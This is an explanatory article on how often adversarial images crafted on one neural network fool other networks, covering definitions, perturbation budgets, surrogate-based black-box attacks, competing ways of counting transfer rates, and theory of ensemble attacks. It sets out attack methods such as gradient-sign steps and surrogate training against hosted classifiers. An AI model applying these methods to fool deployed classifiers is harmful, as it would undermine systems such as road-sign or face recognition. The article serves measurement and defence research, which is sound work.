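# Measuring how often adversarial inputs transfer between neural networks

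## What does it mean for an adversarial input to transfer?

An adversarial input is an input, often a photograph, that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network gives it the wrong label. The change stays within a fixed limit, and people usually don't notice it. Many of these inputs also transfer, meaning that they fool other networks, including ones their maker never had access to. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare an input on their own computer and then use it against a system whose inner workings are secret. The number of networks fooled varies from one adversarial input to another, ranging from only the network it was made for to most of those researchers test.

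### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network that classifies road signs takes in the pixel values of a photograph and produces a score for each label, such as stop, yield or speed limit. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. The network computes the scores from the pixels through layers of simple arithmetic that use numbers called weights, often millions of them. A training program sets the weights by running thousands of labelled photographs through the network and adjusting the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong answers.

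A photograph with n pixel values is a point in a space of n dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label, and the surface where two regions meet is called a decision boundary. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look the same to a person. One is an ordinary photograph, and the other contains a small, precisely computed change that leads a particular network to label it a yield sign. The two photographs are very close together in the space, but a decision boundary runs between them.

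Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual definition. Let f be the classifier, x a photograph that it labels correctly, and δ the change. The altered photograph x′ = x + δ is adversarial when

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Without it the definition would be useless, because anyone can turn a stop sign into a yield sign by replacing the whole picture. The double bars stand for a measure of the change's size, which in work on images is mostly the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) follow common practice and set ε to 16/255, so no value moves by more than 16 steps. A much smaller budget can be enough: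 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a budget of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, to change the label a well-known network gave to one photograph.

Goodfellow and colleagues start their explanation with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If each of the n pixel values moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so with an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 16/255, the total grows by about 94. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but the researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up in the same way.

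### Crafting on one network, testing on another

Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate, for every pixel, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The simplest attack moves each pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction, in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

Later methods take many small steps and repeat the calculation after each one. All of this is white-box crafting, meaning the maker has full access to the network under attack, and it rarely fails. When Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step version against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the network mislabelled 99.6% of the resulting images.

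The owner of a real road-sign system would normally keep its weights secret, which makes the calculation impossible. An attacker can instead send the system many inputs and learn from its answers, or use transfer. To use transfer, the attacker trains or downloads another network, the surrogate model, and crafts the altered stop sign on it. They then show the same picture to the unseen model, which played no part in the crafting. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out the strict version of this condition, in which the attacker sends the attacked model no queries while making the input. The success rate is usually much lower on the unseen model than on the surrogate. The ten-step images fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but they fooled VGG-16, an older network of a broadly similar kind, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, which has a quite different internal design, 7.5% of the time.

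The definition of success depends on the attacker's aim. In untargeted transfer, the unseen model may give the stop sign any wrong label. In targeted transfer, the attacker picks a label in advance, such as "yield", and the attack fails if the model outputs "speed limit". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, which must identify the intruder as somebody with permission to enter rather than as a random stranger. Some researchers, including Katzir and Elovici, instead call transfer targeted when the unseen model gives the same wrong label as the surrogate. The choice of definition affects the rates that a study reports.

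The word "target" is often confusing in this literature because many papers use "target model" for the network under attack and "target label" for the label the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues use the word both ways in a single review, so a reader can come across an untargeted attack on a target model. Other papers call the network under attack the "victim model". The terms "unseen model" and "chosen label" distinguish the two meanings.

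### From an observation to a method of attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer between neural networks at the end of 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues had published gradient-based attacks earlier that year. Szegedy and colleagues coined the phrase "adversarial examples" and showed that small changes to unrelated photographs could make a network label them all "ostrich". They had expected the exact changes to be an accident of one training run. To check, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three small networks. The first two learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. The third had the same layer sizes as the first but learned from the other half. Szegedy and colleagues then made adversarial inputs for the first network and fed them to the other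 two.

| Inputs | Errors by a network with other layer sizes, same training images | Errors by a network with the same layer sizes, other training images |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, smallest change that fools the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same size | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is a weak effect, though more than twice the error from random noise. Enlarging the change raised it to 43%, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. This is probably partly because the smallest successful change moves an input only just across the first network's boundary, so a slightly different boundary in another network can undo it. A transfer rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the budget.

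In 2016 two papers turned the observation into a practical attack. Papernot and colleagues attacked a classifier run by MetaMind, an online service, knowing nothing about its architecture, weights or training data. They sent it inputs they had generated and trained a local surrogate on the labels it returned. MetaMind's network mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial inputs crafted on the surrogate. A few months later, in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) extended the method beyond neural networks. Using 800 queries to each service, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of their adversarial inputs and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%.

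These numbers overstate what an attacker can expect without queries. The surrogates had learned to imitate the models under attack, and the Amazon test allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than 16/255. Goodfellow later wrote that an attacker who trains a separate model on separate data "relies somewhat on luck". The second 2016 paper also tested transfer without imitation. It trained five networks on five separate sets of 10,000 digits and crafted inputs on each network, again with changes of up to 0.3. Every other network mislabelled at least 49% of these inputs.

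### Why one recipe yields many networks

The luck that Goodfellow mentions comes from the random choices made in training a neural network. Training starts from random weights, goes through the images in a random order, and often crops or flips them at random. A number called the random seed determines all these choices. Two engineers can use the same images, architecture and settings and still end up with different networks because their seeds differ.

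In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in its training, changed as little as one weight in one copy, and then trained both identically. This was enough for the copies to reliably reach distinct solutions. The same change made later in training had much less effect.

Networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds can be almost equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular image. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, varying only the seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Yet only 21,736 of the networks (36.2%) classified one unaltered test image correctly.

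Katzir and Elovici explain this by arguing that a decision boundary is fixed by "the Data, Algorithm, and Luck". Training images hold the boundary in place where they are plentiful, but where they are sparse, training does little to move the weights that matter, so the random starting values largely determine where the boundary runs. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial inputs as sitting in low-probability pockets of the input space, where ordinary images are rare. If both descriptions are right, the label a network gives an altered stop sign should depend more on chance than the label it gives a normal one.

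### The unseen model as a draw from a population

Once a network's training is over, there is nothing random about whether a given picture fools it. The road-sign system in a particular car either labels the altered stop sign "yield" or it does not. The attacker, however, does not know which network is in the car. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore suggest treating the unseen model as if somebody had drawn it at random from the pool of all the models it might be. Call that pool the model population, F. The transfer probability of an altered picture x′ with true label y is then

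p(x′) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y ], with f drawn at random from F.

For a targeted attack with chosen label t, the condition becomes f(x′) = t. If t is "yield" and a third of the networks in the population give the altered stop sign that label, its targeted transfer probability is one third. Transfer probability is defined for a single picture, while a transfer rate is the share of a set of pictures that fools an unseen model, or the average of that share over several unseen models.

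*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also describes training as sampling a network's weights from a probability distribution. It defines the most transferable input as the one with the highest expected loss over that distribution. Jordan's 36.2% is likewise an average over trained networks, but for an unmodified image. The same measurement on an adversarial input would estimate one minus that input's untargeted transfer probability.

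The definition is incomplete until someone specifies what F contains. For Levy and colleagues, that depends on what the attacker knows. If the attacker has the full recipe for the road-sign system, F should contain networks that differ only in their seed. If the attacker knows only that the system classifies road signs, F must also include other architectures and other training images, and the same altered stop sign may have a very different probability in this wider population. The wider population is also harder to define. Seeds come from a random number generator, so "at random" has a clear meaning for them, but companies don't choose architectures at random, so whoever computes the probability has to decide how much weight to give each one.

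Katzir and Elovici object to thinking about transfer in terms of probabilities. Their example is a fugitive who hopes to get past an airport's face-recognition system. An 80% chance of success is no use to someone who faces arrest in the other 20% of cases, so they conclude that studies of average rates have exaggerated the threat. This is a good argument about attackers who get one attempt and face serious consequences if it fails, but it is much weaker for a spammer or a malware author, who can send thousands of inputs and lose little when most of them fail. Average rates also still matter to defenders, because they cannot choose which kind of attacker they face and an 80% transfer rate is a much greater risk than a 2% rate.

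Defenders have practical reasons to measure how often attacks transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports that emerging regulations and standards put pressure on organisations to quantify their exposure to adversarial attacks, and describes transferred attacks as especially hard to evaluate. An operator of road-sign classifiers, for example, would want to know what share of its systems a single altered sign could fool, and whether a planned training change would reduce that share.

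Researchers need to measure transfer on more than one unseen model to compare attacks and models fairly, because the attack that does better on one model can do worse on another. Wang and colleagues tested two attack methods, PI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, using each to craft adversarial inputs on ResNet-50. PI-FGSM beat VMI-FGSM against VGG-16, by 74.9% to 70.8%, but VMI-FGSM won against ViT, by 31.9% to 16.3%.

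## What exactly does a transfer rate count?

Researchers calculate transfer rates in different ways. Some divide the number of successes by the number of inputs they crafted. Others leave out inputs that failed on the surrogate, or photographs that the unseen model misclassified before anyone altered them. They also disagree about what counts as a targeted success. One experiment can therefore give several correct rates.

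An invented experiment shows how large the differences can be. An attacker takes 1,000 photographs that the surrogate labels correctly and alters each one to produce a chosen wrong label. The surrogate gives the chosen label to 900 of the altered photographs and still labels the other 100 correctly. The attacker then shows all 1,000 to an unseen model, which mislabels 300 of them, made up of 250 of the 900 that worked on the surrogate and 50 of the 100 that failed. The unseen model had already mislabelled those 50 before they were altered. It gives the chosen label to 36 photographs, all among the 900.

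### Untargeted rates

Let g be the surrogate, f the unseen model, x an original photograph with true label y, and x′ the altered version. The simplest untargeted rate includes everything:

rate over all inputs = (number with f(x′) ≠ y) / (number crafted).

In the example this is 300/1,000, or 30%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 image classifiers, uses this rate and includes the inputs that failed to fool the surrogate. The usual name today is "attack success rate", though *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fooling rate". In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues instead report the percentage of altered images that the unseen model still labels correctly, which they call "accuracy", so a lower number means more transfer.

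Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, count only inputs that fooled the surrogate, meaning that it labelled the original correctly and the altered version wrongly:

rate among successes = (number with g(x) = y, g(x′) ≠ y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (number with g(x) = y and g(x′) ≠ y).

This gives 250/900, or 27.8%. It applies to an attacker who first tests each input on their own model and discards the failures. Kurakin and colleagues also report the unfiltered rate, which applies to an attacker who alters and sends every available picture. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, call the filtered rate the untargeted transfer rate, or uTR.

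A third option is to leave out errors the unseen model would have made without the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this by counting only images that the unseen detector classified correctly before the attack. In the example, that leaves 950 photographs and 250 errors, a rate of 26.3%.

The three results are close here because the unseen model makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs. The gap can be much larger on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues measured a rate of 13% with their filter and 32% without it for one multi-step attack between two networks. The attack fooled the surrogate more than 99% of the time, so failed attacks cannot explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from photographs that the networks mislabelled before the attack, since a network of this type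 gets about 22% of ImageNet photographs wrong. For a single-step attack, which often failed on the surrogate, the filter raised the rate slightly, from 52% to 56%. The single-step attack's rate was therefore 20 percentage points higher than the multi-step attack's without the filter and 43 points higher with it.

The same problem affects the transfer probability of a single image. Almost 64% of Jordan's networks mislabelled the same unaltered test image, so an adversarial version of it could have an untargeted transfer probability of about 64% even if the alteration had no effect.

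*LOTOS* (2024), a paper on training groups of networks that don't share weaknesses, argues for a conditional probability. It objects that a joint probability, the share of all inputs that fool both networks (250/1,000, or 25%, in the example), also depends on how accurate the two networks are and how well the attack works on the surrogate. This is a good reason to filter when comparing pairs of networks, but it is less convincing for someone who runs a classifier and wants to know how many altered pictures it will get wrong. That person needs the 30%, along with the error rate on the same pictures before the attack.

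Filtering also changes which photographs researchers test, because many studies keep only those that every network in the comparison labels correctly. Adding one weak network can shrink this set considerably. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) used only photographs that seven networks, including the old and fairly inaccurate AlexNet, all classified correctly. That left 19,025 photographs, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set. These are presumably easier than average to classify, so a transfer rate measured on them may understate the rate for ordinary photographs.

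### Targeted rates

For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues use the "matching rate", the percentage of inputs to which the unseen model gives the chosen label t:

matching rate = (number with f(x′) = t) / (number crafted).

For the 1,000 photographs in the example, this is 36/1,000, or 3.6%. The targeted transfer rate, or tTR, of Inkawhich and colleagues asks how many of the inputs that produced the chosen label on the surrogate also produce it on the unseen model:

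tTR = (number with g(x′) = t and f(x′) = t) / (number with g(x′) = t).

This is 36/900, or 4%. Inkawhich and colleagues also report a "targeted success rate", which counts an attack even if it fails on the surrogate, but covers only photographs that both networks originally labelled correctly.

| Inputs counted | Number | Untargeted rate | Targeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crafted inputs | 1,000 | 30.0% | 3.6% |
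| Inputs that worked on the surrogate | 900 | 27.8% | 4.0% |
| Inputs whose originals the unseen model labelled correctly | 950 | 26.3% | 3.8% |

Katzir and Elovici define transfer for one input and one unseen model at a time, using two functions that equal 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

- non-targeted: 1 if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(x′) ≠ g(x);
- targeted: 1 if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) = g(x′).

The second function contains no chosen label. This makes no difference when an attack has produced the chosen label on the surrogate, so the example still gives 36 successes. But the function also works for an untargeted attack, where the surrogate's wrong label is whatever the attack happened to produce. A "targeted transfer rate" from such a study shows how often two networks make the same mistake, not whether an attacker could have chosen it. Both functions also compare the unseen model's answer with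 its answer on the original input instead of the true label. If the unseen model was wrong about the original and the alteration corrects it, the non-targeted function still counts a success.

Some papers define "untargeted" more narrowly. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) use it only for inputs that were meant to produce a chosen label but produced a different wrong label on the unseen model. By that definition, the example has 214 untargeted successes instead of 250, because the 36 targeted successes are excluded.

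### Chance and label agreement

When an unseen model misclassifies an input, its output will sometimes match the attacker's chosen label by chance. If its errors were spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels in a K-class problem, this would happen with probability 1/(K − 1), which is 1 in 9 (11.1%) for ten classes and 1 in 999 (0.1%) for a thousand.

The number to compare with chance is the label agreement among transferred errors. This is the share of inputs fooling both networks for which both give the same wrong label:

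label agreement = (number with f(x′) = g(x′) ≠ y) / (number with f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≠ y).

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, call these cases "same mistakes" and contrast them with "different mistakes", where both networks are wrong but give different labels. In the example, the labels match in 36 of 250 cases, or 14.4%. With ten classes, choosing wrong labels uniformly at random would produce about 28 matches on average, and 36 or more over 5% of the time. With a thousand classes, it would produce an average of only one match in every four such experiments, so 36 matches would be very strong evidence that the networks share something.

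When every successful input makes the surrogate predict the chosen label, the targeted transfer rate (tTR) is the untargeted rate (uTR) multiplied by label agreement (27.8% × 14.4% = 4%). An attack can therefore raise its targeted rate by causing more errors in the unseen model, even if no larger share of those errors has the chosen label. This makes a targeted rate hard to interpret without the untargeted rate.

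A baseline that treats every wrong label as equally likely is too simple, because networks confuse some classes far more often than others. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial inputs that had transferred between seven ImageNet networks. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the unseen model's top five guesses for the unaltered photograph. One of those five is the correct label, so the other four each account for about 18% of cases on average, compared with about 0.03% for each of the remaining 995 labels. When the photograph showed a dog, the wrong label was another kind of canine 84.6% of the time.

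Targeted results therefore depend on how researchers choose the target labels. If the chosen label for a photograph of a terrier is a similar terrier, many hits will be accidents. Liu and colleagues avoided this by hand-picking labels far in meaning from the true one, while Inkawhich and colleagues drew them at random in their test with all 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues aimed some of their attacks at the label the surrogate ranked least likely, which is probably even harder to hit. A fairer baseline than 1 in 999 would be how often the unseen model gives the chosen label when the attack is aimed at a different one.

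### How the budget changes the rate

The transfer rate keeps rising with the perturbation budget ε even after nearly all inputs fool the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of inputs that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, but the number that transferred grew by more than 20%. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that researchers have been moving from the traditional 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255, because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks.

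Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, measured how much this matters. They ran seven attacks on ResNet-50, using 500 photographs that all the networks labelled correctly, and tested the altered images on three newer networks. One attack was ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), a many-step method with no features to help it transfer. OPS, a recent method, transferred best in every test.

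| Aim | Budget | PGD, average transfer rate | OPS, average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong label | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Chosen label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Chosen label | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

OPS succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in all four tests, so the drop is almost entirely a loss of transfer. Two papers could report 71.9% and 0.3% for the same attack on the same networks.

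Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the common untargeted test at 16/255 overstates "genuine" transfer, because a change that large may damage the picture enough to make any network misclassify it. They recommend untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 as a second check. They advise against relying on targeted tests at 4/255, because nearly every attack scores zero and the results don't distinguish between them.

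The argument is only partly convincing. PGD had the same 16/255 budget and fooled the networks just 6.2% of the time, so a large budget alone is not enough. How the attack uses the budget matters a great deal, and the surrogate matters too. When the researchers crafted PGD inputs on a Swin-B network that its developers had trained to resist adversarial inputs, the average transfer rate to ordinary networks rose to 78.5%. The higher rates are also the relevant ones for an attacker who can make changes of 16/255. The smaller budget is better for finding out whether networks share precise weaknesses, which is what Wang, Zheng and colleagues wanted to know.

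They add two further controls. The first is to test transfer between an ordinary and a resistant version of the same architecture, to check whether similar design is enough for transfer. With ResNet-50 at 4/255, no attack exceeded 2.2% from the ordinary version to the resistant one, or 6.4% in the other direction. The second adjusts for how hard the unseen model is to fool at all:

normalised transfer rate = (transfer rate to the unseen model) / (success rate of a direct attack on that model).

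Inputs crafted on the resistant Swin-B fooled a resistant ViT-B 13.6% of the time. Attacking that ViT-B directly succeeded only 42% of the time, so the transferred inputs succeeded about a third as often as a direct attack.

Comparisons between attacks also go wrong when one alters the image more, because the larger changes alone may make it transfer better, as Petrov and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They let each attack run freely, then trimmed its changes to a common limit and rounded the pixels to whole numbers, as saving to an ordinary image file would. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the changes by their root mean square, which averaged about 23 steps out of 255 in their main untargeted tests. Under a budget of 16/255 that average cannot exceed 16, so their rates aren't comparable with most later ones.

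### Measuring the change needed instead

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that a success rate at one fixed budget is the wrong measure. An attacker who crafts inputs on a very resistant surrogate has to make large changes to fool it, and changes that large will fool most weaker networks too. The success rate will be high even if the direction of the changes found with the surrogate was poor.

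Their alternative is to take the direction of change that the surrogate suggests and find the smallest step along it that fools the unseen model. They do the same for two reference attacks. One is a white-box attack on the unseen model itself. The other is a black-box attack, which sends the unseen model up to 2,000 queries per image and sees only the labels it returns. If d is the average size of change each attack needs, the score works out as

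T = (d_black − d_transfer) / (d_black − d_white).

A transferred attack scores 1 if it needs changes as small as the white-box attack does, 0 if it needs changes as large as the black-box attack does, and less than 0 if it needs larger ones. If the white-box attack needed an average change of 0.2, the black-box attack 10 and the transferred attack 5.1, the score would be 0.5.

Maho and colleagues tested 48 networks on 100 photographs. Against one of them, a small CoatLite model, the white-box attack reached a 50% success rate with a change of 0.19 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, while the black-box attack needed 9.7. An attack transferred from a randomly chosen surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack. Even when the attacker knew the best single surrogate for each unseen model, the average score was below 0.5.

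These results are a useful corrective to high success rates at large budgets, but the comparison is not quite fair to transfer attacks. The black-box attack gets thousands of queries, while many attackers rely on transfer because they can't send any. In another respect, the method makes transfer look more effective than it is, because it assumes the attacker knows exactly how far to go in each direction. Finding that distance in practice would take at least a few queries.

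### Which photographs?

Some photographs are much easier to attack than others. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues crafted adversarial inputs from their 19,025 photographs with a budget of 38/255, more than twice the usual one. To see how much the choice of photographs matters, they drew 1,000 at random, measured PGD's transfer rate from one vision transformer to a larger one, and repeated this 10,000 times. The rate averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%.

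That range is about what ordinary sampling error would produce for any sample of this size. With a true rate of 44.7%, the rate measured on 1,000 photographs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of draws should land within three points of the average, and the most extreme of 10,000 draws should fall roughly six points from it on either side. A study that uses only 100 photographs can easily be off by ten points. Testing competing attacks on the same photographs removes part of this error from the comparison.

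The selection of photographs, whether deliberate or accidental, is a bigger problem. The researchers ranked the photographs by how close a network's second-choice label came to its first choice on the unaltered image. With the same attack and the same two networks, the average transfer rate was 72.8% for the tenth of photographs where the two labels were closest and 27.5% for the tenth where the network was surest. Petrov and Hospedales used only photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly with at least 98% confidence, so their rates are probably lower than a random selection would give.

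Networks mislabel some of the easy photographs even after simple changes that aren't attacks. When Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues applied random noise or a change in contrast within the same budget, at least one of the seven networks mislabeled 49% of the photographs. Comparing against random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues did, is still the simplest way to find out how much of a transfer rate is due to the attack.

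## Why can the probability of transfer not be computed directly?

The transfer probability of an altered picture is an average over all the networks that a training procedure could produce. Computing it exactly requires knowing how likely each network is and what label it gives the picture. This is easy for two very simple classifiers but impossible in practice for neural networks, so researchers train a limited number of networks and count how many misclassify the picture.

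### An average over trained weights

Two networks with the same architecture differ only in their weights. Let θ be the full list of weights, f_θ the network that has them, and P the probability distribution of the weights that training produces. The untargeted transfer probability of a picture x′ with true label y is then an expectation, which is an average that gives each network as much influence as its probability:

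p(x′) = E[ 1{f_θ(x′) ≠ y} ] = ∫ 1{f_θ(x′) ≠ y} dP(θ).

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the network mislabels the picture and 0 if it doesn't.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. The input is the number 0, and the attacker can move it by at most 1 in either direction. The population contains two equally likely classifiers. One mislabels anything below −1/2, and the other mislabels anything above 1/2. The transfer probability is therefore 0 from −1/2 to 1/2, and 1/2 everywhere else. No input fools both classifiers, so the best attack succeeds half the time.

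### What is missing for real networks

Nobody has a formula for P. Training reaches the final weights through thousands of small updates, each of which depends on all the earlier ones, and a formula would have to account for every path training might take. Even with a formula, computing the integral would be impractical because it runs over every weight in the network. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so trying only two values for each would mean checking 2 to the power of 25 million networks.

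If the training recipe is fixed and only the random seed varies, the integral becomes a finite sum. A 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values, and in principle someone could train a network with each one. Levy and colleagues note that training a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet can take up to four days on common hardware. At that speed, one machine would need about 47 million years to train a network with every seed, and just over a year to train 100 networks. Smaller networks take much less compute, as Jordan's 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks show. Researchers can therefore estimate the probability from a sample of trained networks, though the compute needed for training limits how precise the estimate can be.

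The probability of transfer depends on which networks belong in the population, and more computing power would not settle that. Katzir and Elovici crafted adversarial inputs on a small network trained on handwritten digits, then tested them on 100 networks that differed from the first only in their starting weights and on 100 random forests, classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees. The average transfer probability was 0.08 for the networks and 0.74 for the forests. If the two kinds are considered equally likely, the overall probability is 0.41, but if a forest is expected only one time in ten, it is about 0.15. The ranking of the inputs also differed between the two kinds, with a correlation of only 0.24 between an input's two probabilities. Forests and neural networks work very differently, so the gap between two neural architectures may well be smaller.

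### Searching for the most transferable input

An attacker usually wants the picture with the highest transfer probability that the perturbation budget allows. Finding it means solving

maximise p(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A budget of 16/255 allows up to 33 levels for each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph 224 pixels square, so the number of permitted pictures has more than 228,000 digits. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* concludes that no organisation can test all possible inputs, or all the surrogates an attacker might use. This is true, but size alone doesn't make a search hard, since attacks on a single known network search the same space and almost always succeed.

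The search gets harder when one picture has to fool many networks. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied this problem for an attacker who knows every classifier. With n classifiers and k labels, the input space can be divided into as many as kⁿ regions, and no classifier's label changes within a region. The transfer probability is therefore constant within each region, and the attacker needs to find the region within the budget where it is highest. A hundred networks with ten labels each could produce 10¹⁰⁰ regions.

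Perdomo and Singer proved that an algorithm can efficiently find the best attack on a small, fixed number of linear classifiers. If the number of classifiers can grow with the number of dimensions, the problem is NP-hard, even with only two labels. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Meunier and colleagues give a short argument for the same conclusion. A linear classifier with two labels chooses between them by whether a weighted total of the input values is positive or negative. If the original input is all zeros and a negative total means the wrong label, the attacker needs a change that makes the total negative for as many classifiers as possible. This is equivalent to training a new linear classifier to make as few errors as possible, where each original classifier's weights are a data point and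 the attacker's change is the new classifier's weights. That training problem is well known to be NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case, and attackers often do better. Perdomo and Singer also proved that if some permitted change fools every two-label linear classifier in a set, ordinary gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to the best attack. Such a change often existed in their experiments. There is no similar guarantee for neural networks.

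### How much an attacker loses by using a sample

Attackers craft inputs on a few surrogates, not on the whole population. Yao and colleagues worked out a theory of how much this costs them. They define two quantities for an altered picture, where ℓ is the loss:

- population risk, the average loss over all networks: L_P(x′) = E[ ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ];
- empirical risk, the average loss over N surrogates: L_E(x′) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θᵢ(x′), y).

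If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the population risk is the transfer probability and the empirical risk is the share of surrogates fooled. Let x* be the permitted picture with the highest population risk, and x′ the one with the highest empirical risk, which is the one the attacker finds. Yao and colleagues call the difference in population risk between them the transferability error:

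TE(x′) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x′).

If the best permitted picture would fool 60% of networks and the attacker's picture fools 45%, the transferability error is 0.15. A picture can have a small error and still transfer poorly. For example, if no permitted picture fools more than 2% of networks, a picture that fools 2% has an error of zero.

Their first result is that the transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the two risks:

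TE(x′) ≤ 2 × max |L_P − L_E|, over all inputs.

The proof takes two steps. The attacker chose x′ because it has the highest empirical risk, so L_E(x′) − L_E(x*) cannot be negative, and adding it to the transferability error can only make the total larger. Rearranging the terms gives

TE(x′) ≤ [L_P(x*) − L_E(x*)] + [L_E(x′) − L_P(x′)].

Each bracket is a gap between the two risks for one picture, so neither bracket can exceed the largest such gap. If the surrogates' average is always within 0.05 of the population's, the attacker loses at most 0.1.

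The proof assumes that the attacker finds the exact maximum of the empirical risk, which can be NP-hard. Real attacks take a limited number of gradient steps and may stop before reaching it. If an attack ends 0.2 below the maximum, the argument still works, but the bound on the error rises by 0.2.

### Vulnerability and diversity

Yao and colleagues then split the population risk into two parts. They treat a network's output as a single number and use the squared difference between that number and the true label as the loss. If f̄ is the average output over the population, then

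L_P(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var(f_θ(x′)).

The first part, which they call vulnerability, measures how wrong the networks are on average. The second, diversity, measures how much the networks' outputs differ. Since L_P(x*) is fixed, raising either part reduces the transferability error. They conclude that attackers should choose surrogates that are both strong and varied, but expect a trade-off between the two.

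The equation is correct, but it measures loss, and a higher loss doesn't always mean that more networks are fooled. Suppose the true label is +1 and a negative output counts as a mistake. Every network gives picture A an output of −0.5, so picture A fools all of them. Half of the networks give picture B an output of −2 and the other half give it +1, so picture B fools only half. The average output is −0.5 for both pictures, so both have a vulnerability of 2.25. Picture B also has a diversity of 2.25, so its population risk is 4.5, twice that of picture A, even though it fools fewer networks.

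The equation also doesn't show that varied surrogates help, because its variance is over the whole population, not the attacker's sample. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Yao and colleagues note that some attack methods try to make the surrogates more different from each other, while others try to reduce the differences between their gradients.

To test the theory, Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. Three of the six network designs had one to three fully connected layers, and the other three had one to three convolutional layers. They trained each design with every combination of three kinds of image transformation and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The unseen model was a ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, which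 they trained separately on each set.

They first ran a 20-step attack and measured the results after each step. The success rate and the loss rose steadily on all three datasets. Diversity was about a tenth as large as the loss and followed no consistent pattern. On the digits and clothing it rose and then fell, and on CIFAR-10 it depended on the type of network and the weight decay. They then increased the number of surrogates in an attack, up to 18, and the success rate rose again.

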